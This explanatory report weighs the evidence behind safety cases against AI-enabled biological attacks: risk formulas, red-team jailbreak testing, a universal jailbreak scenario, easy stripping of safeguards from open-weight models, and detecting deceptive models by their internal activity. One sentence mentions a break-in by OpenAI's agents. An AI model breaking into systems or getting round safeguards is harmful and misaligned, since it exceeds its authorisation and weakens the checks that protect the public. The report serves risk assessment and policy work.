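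Behavioural evidence comes from a model's outputs, including its answers on benchmarks and its responses to attempts to bypass safeguards. Most existing evidence on biological risk is behavioural. It can more easily show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, because testers can try only a small fraction of possible requests.

Cognitive evidence comes from a model's internal activity. Researchers might, for example, learn to recognise the activity that represents biological weapons and use it to check whether a model that answers badly really lacks the knowledge. Wasil and colleagues propose testing such methods on models that behave identically for different reasons, to see whether developers can tell which are deceptive. They acknowledged in 2024 that this research had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

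Developmental evidence concerns how the developer built the model. The most ambitious kind is a mathematical proof that a system will stay within certain limits, but researchers have few such proofs for advanced models. Even a proof about the software would not show how many people want to carry out an attack or whether a harmless-looking answer could help them. A more practical kind is a record of what the developer removed from the training data.

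Operational evidence covers security, safety culture and the ability to respond to emergencies. Security matters because someone who stole a model's parameters could run it without the company's safeguards. Nuclear inspectors assess safety culture by observing work, interviewing staff and examining past decisions, and Wasil and colleagues suggest similar assessments for AI companies. A good result would make the other evidence more credible, but nobody knows how to convert that result into a probability.

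### Claiming that safeguards are enough

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows what a control case could look like. The developer in the example is hypothetical, so the paper tests a method of argument and does not measure any real safeguards.

Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. A paid team then tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how long this takes. The developer adds the time that attackers would lose when it bans their accounts. It then estimates how many attackers would give up, using this formula for the expected harm per year:

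risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a success. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. The developer calculates the risk without the model and again with the safeguarded model, and the difference is the uplift. If a novice has a 5% chance of success after 60 days with an unprotected model, and the safeguards delay the novice by 30 days, the novice reaches 5% only after 90 days.

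By Righetti's estimates, only a quarter of the people who would work on such a project for three months would continue for a year. Safeguards that extended the necessary work from three months to a year would therefore stop three-quarters of those who would otherwise have finished. That would be a large benefit, but the limit in his main scenario requires a 99.9% reduction.

Clymer and colleagues rely on the developer to keep looking for weaknesses while the model is in use, rather than on a single test before release. If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the developer must correct the problem within a month. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless, but the risk takes three months to pass the limit because attackers still need time for the rest of their project. A month is therefore fast enough in that case. A month would be too slow for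 an attack that took only a few days or needed only a few answers.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are doubtful. Their formula, which they call a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", treats attempts as independent and assumes that AI affects the risk only by changing how long an attack takes. Several claims also rest on expert judgement, including the claim that the AI model is dangerous only because it could help novices. Few developers could defend that claim today. Anthropic, for example, has said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

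Published evidence does not come close to showing that real safeguards reduce risk as much as the limit would require. The misuse reports described earlier include safeguard failures at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In one scenario, experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected safeguards to remove nine-tenths of the added risk. Even that reduction would leave the added risk at 90 times the limit in Righetti's main scenario.

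### Why open weights remove this argument

A control case requires the developer to keep control of the model, but the developer of an open-weight model gives up control on release. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Anthropic discovered the biological misuse of Claude partly because it runs the model itself.

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra reports that her team found several open-weight models to be about as capable as the leading closed ones, and that the open-weight models' safeguards were easy and cheap to remove. She adds that closed models can also be tampered with, but their developers can at least respond. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls control over access the most consequential layer of protection because it determines whether a developer can enforce the later layers.

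The developer of an open-weight model would need to show that the model remains unable to provide dangerous help even after someone modifies it. The developer could try to achieve this by removing dangerous material from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents evidence that such filtering can make language models more resistant to tampering, but its models were less capable than comparable open-weight models, and it tested only a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

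The evidence is weaker for biological design tools. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), developers have relied on filtering training data to protect these tools, but earlier research had not established how well this withstands tampering. Further training can restore some of what filtering removed. One study of language models found that filtering worked better as the models grew, but its largest model had less than a twentieth as many parameters as Evo 2.

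Few developers of open-weight models seem to be collecting the evidence they would need. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all of the paper's proposed testing standards, and most met none.

Open release may still be the right choice. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that open models make AI more accessible and help defenders find weaknesses. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on closed models blocked some of the work. A regulator might decide that such benefits justify the risk, but it could not rely on the developer's safeguards to show that the risk was below one in 100,000.

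### Barriers outside the model

Some barriers still work when an attacker uses an open-weight model. RAND (2026) proposes nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one expands the screening of customers and materials. Two would detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and sharing warning signs. The other three aim to deter attackers through early warning, the ability to identify who was responsible, and a rapid response to outbreaks.

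RAND recommends several layers of defense because attackers differ. Restrictions on information and materials might stop a person working alone, but a state could often get around them. A state might be more worried about being identified, or might see less point in an attack that vaccines would quickly contain. Deterrence would be much less effective against a small group that did not care about surviving.

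Sharing information could also help with the problem of dependent barriers. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, someone who uses several AI models and suppliers may look harmless to each company, even though the companies' combined records would show a worrying pattern. However, if every company relied on the same warning system, its failure would weaken several barriers at once.

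RAND says the nine measures together could "meaningfully lower" the risk, but its announcement gives no figure. Work on how to measure success is recent. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* describes a May 2026 workshop at which 15 experts discussed how to judge whether this kind of intervention succeeds, as well as its obstacles and dependencies. RAND also warns that some of the nine measures will take years to build and that several would be less effective if the United States acted alone.

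Guerra and her interviewer explain in a RAND podcast (2026) that the strategy is meant for events at least ten times the scale of Covid-19. Righetti defines an epidemic as an event with at least 10,000 deaths. Evidence that the measures prevented the largest disasters would therefore not show that they kept the risk of smaller epidemics within the limit.

Outside barriers can be very valuable without bringing the risk below a numerical limit. If they halved every attacker's chance of success, the yearly risk in Righetti's AI scenario would fall from 1.05% to about 0.53%. The part that AI adds would fall from 0.9 to 0.45 percentage points, which is still 450 times the limit.

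These barriers also have drawbacks. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra says that openly available biological data and tools worry her more than the private ones that companies already protect. She wants scientists to keep access to the most sensitive data through a tiered system. She also thinks that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, which would leave some time to build such a system.

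### Rankings, orders of magnitude and exact figures

Evidence is most reliable when it ranks two options. If two models are equally capable, but the first model's safeguards let through one attacker in ten and the second's let through one in 100, the second adds about a tenth as much risk, however many attackers there are. A regulator could use this comparison to require better safeguards without knowing the yearly probability of an attack. The benefit to society would be smaller if attackers could switch to the first model.

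Evidence can sometimes establish an order of magnitude for one part of the problem. About 3,000 well-designed trials could show that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 attempts against the methods that testers know. Establishing an order of magnitude for the yearly risk as a whole is much harder. Righetti's 90% interval for his AI scenario runs from 0.15% to 13%, almost two orders of magnitude, and does not allow for the possibility that his whole approach is wrong.

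No available evidence could distinguish a yearly risk of one in 100,000 from one in 50,000 or one in 200,000. It is much easier to show that a developer has exceeded the limit. If testers got past a model's safeguards half the time, the added risk in Righetti's scenario would be 450 times the limit. Even if he had overestimated the number of willing attackers by a factor of 100, the added risk would still be more than four times the limit.
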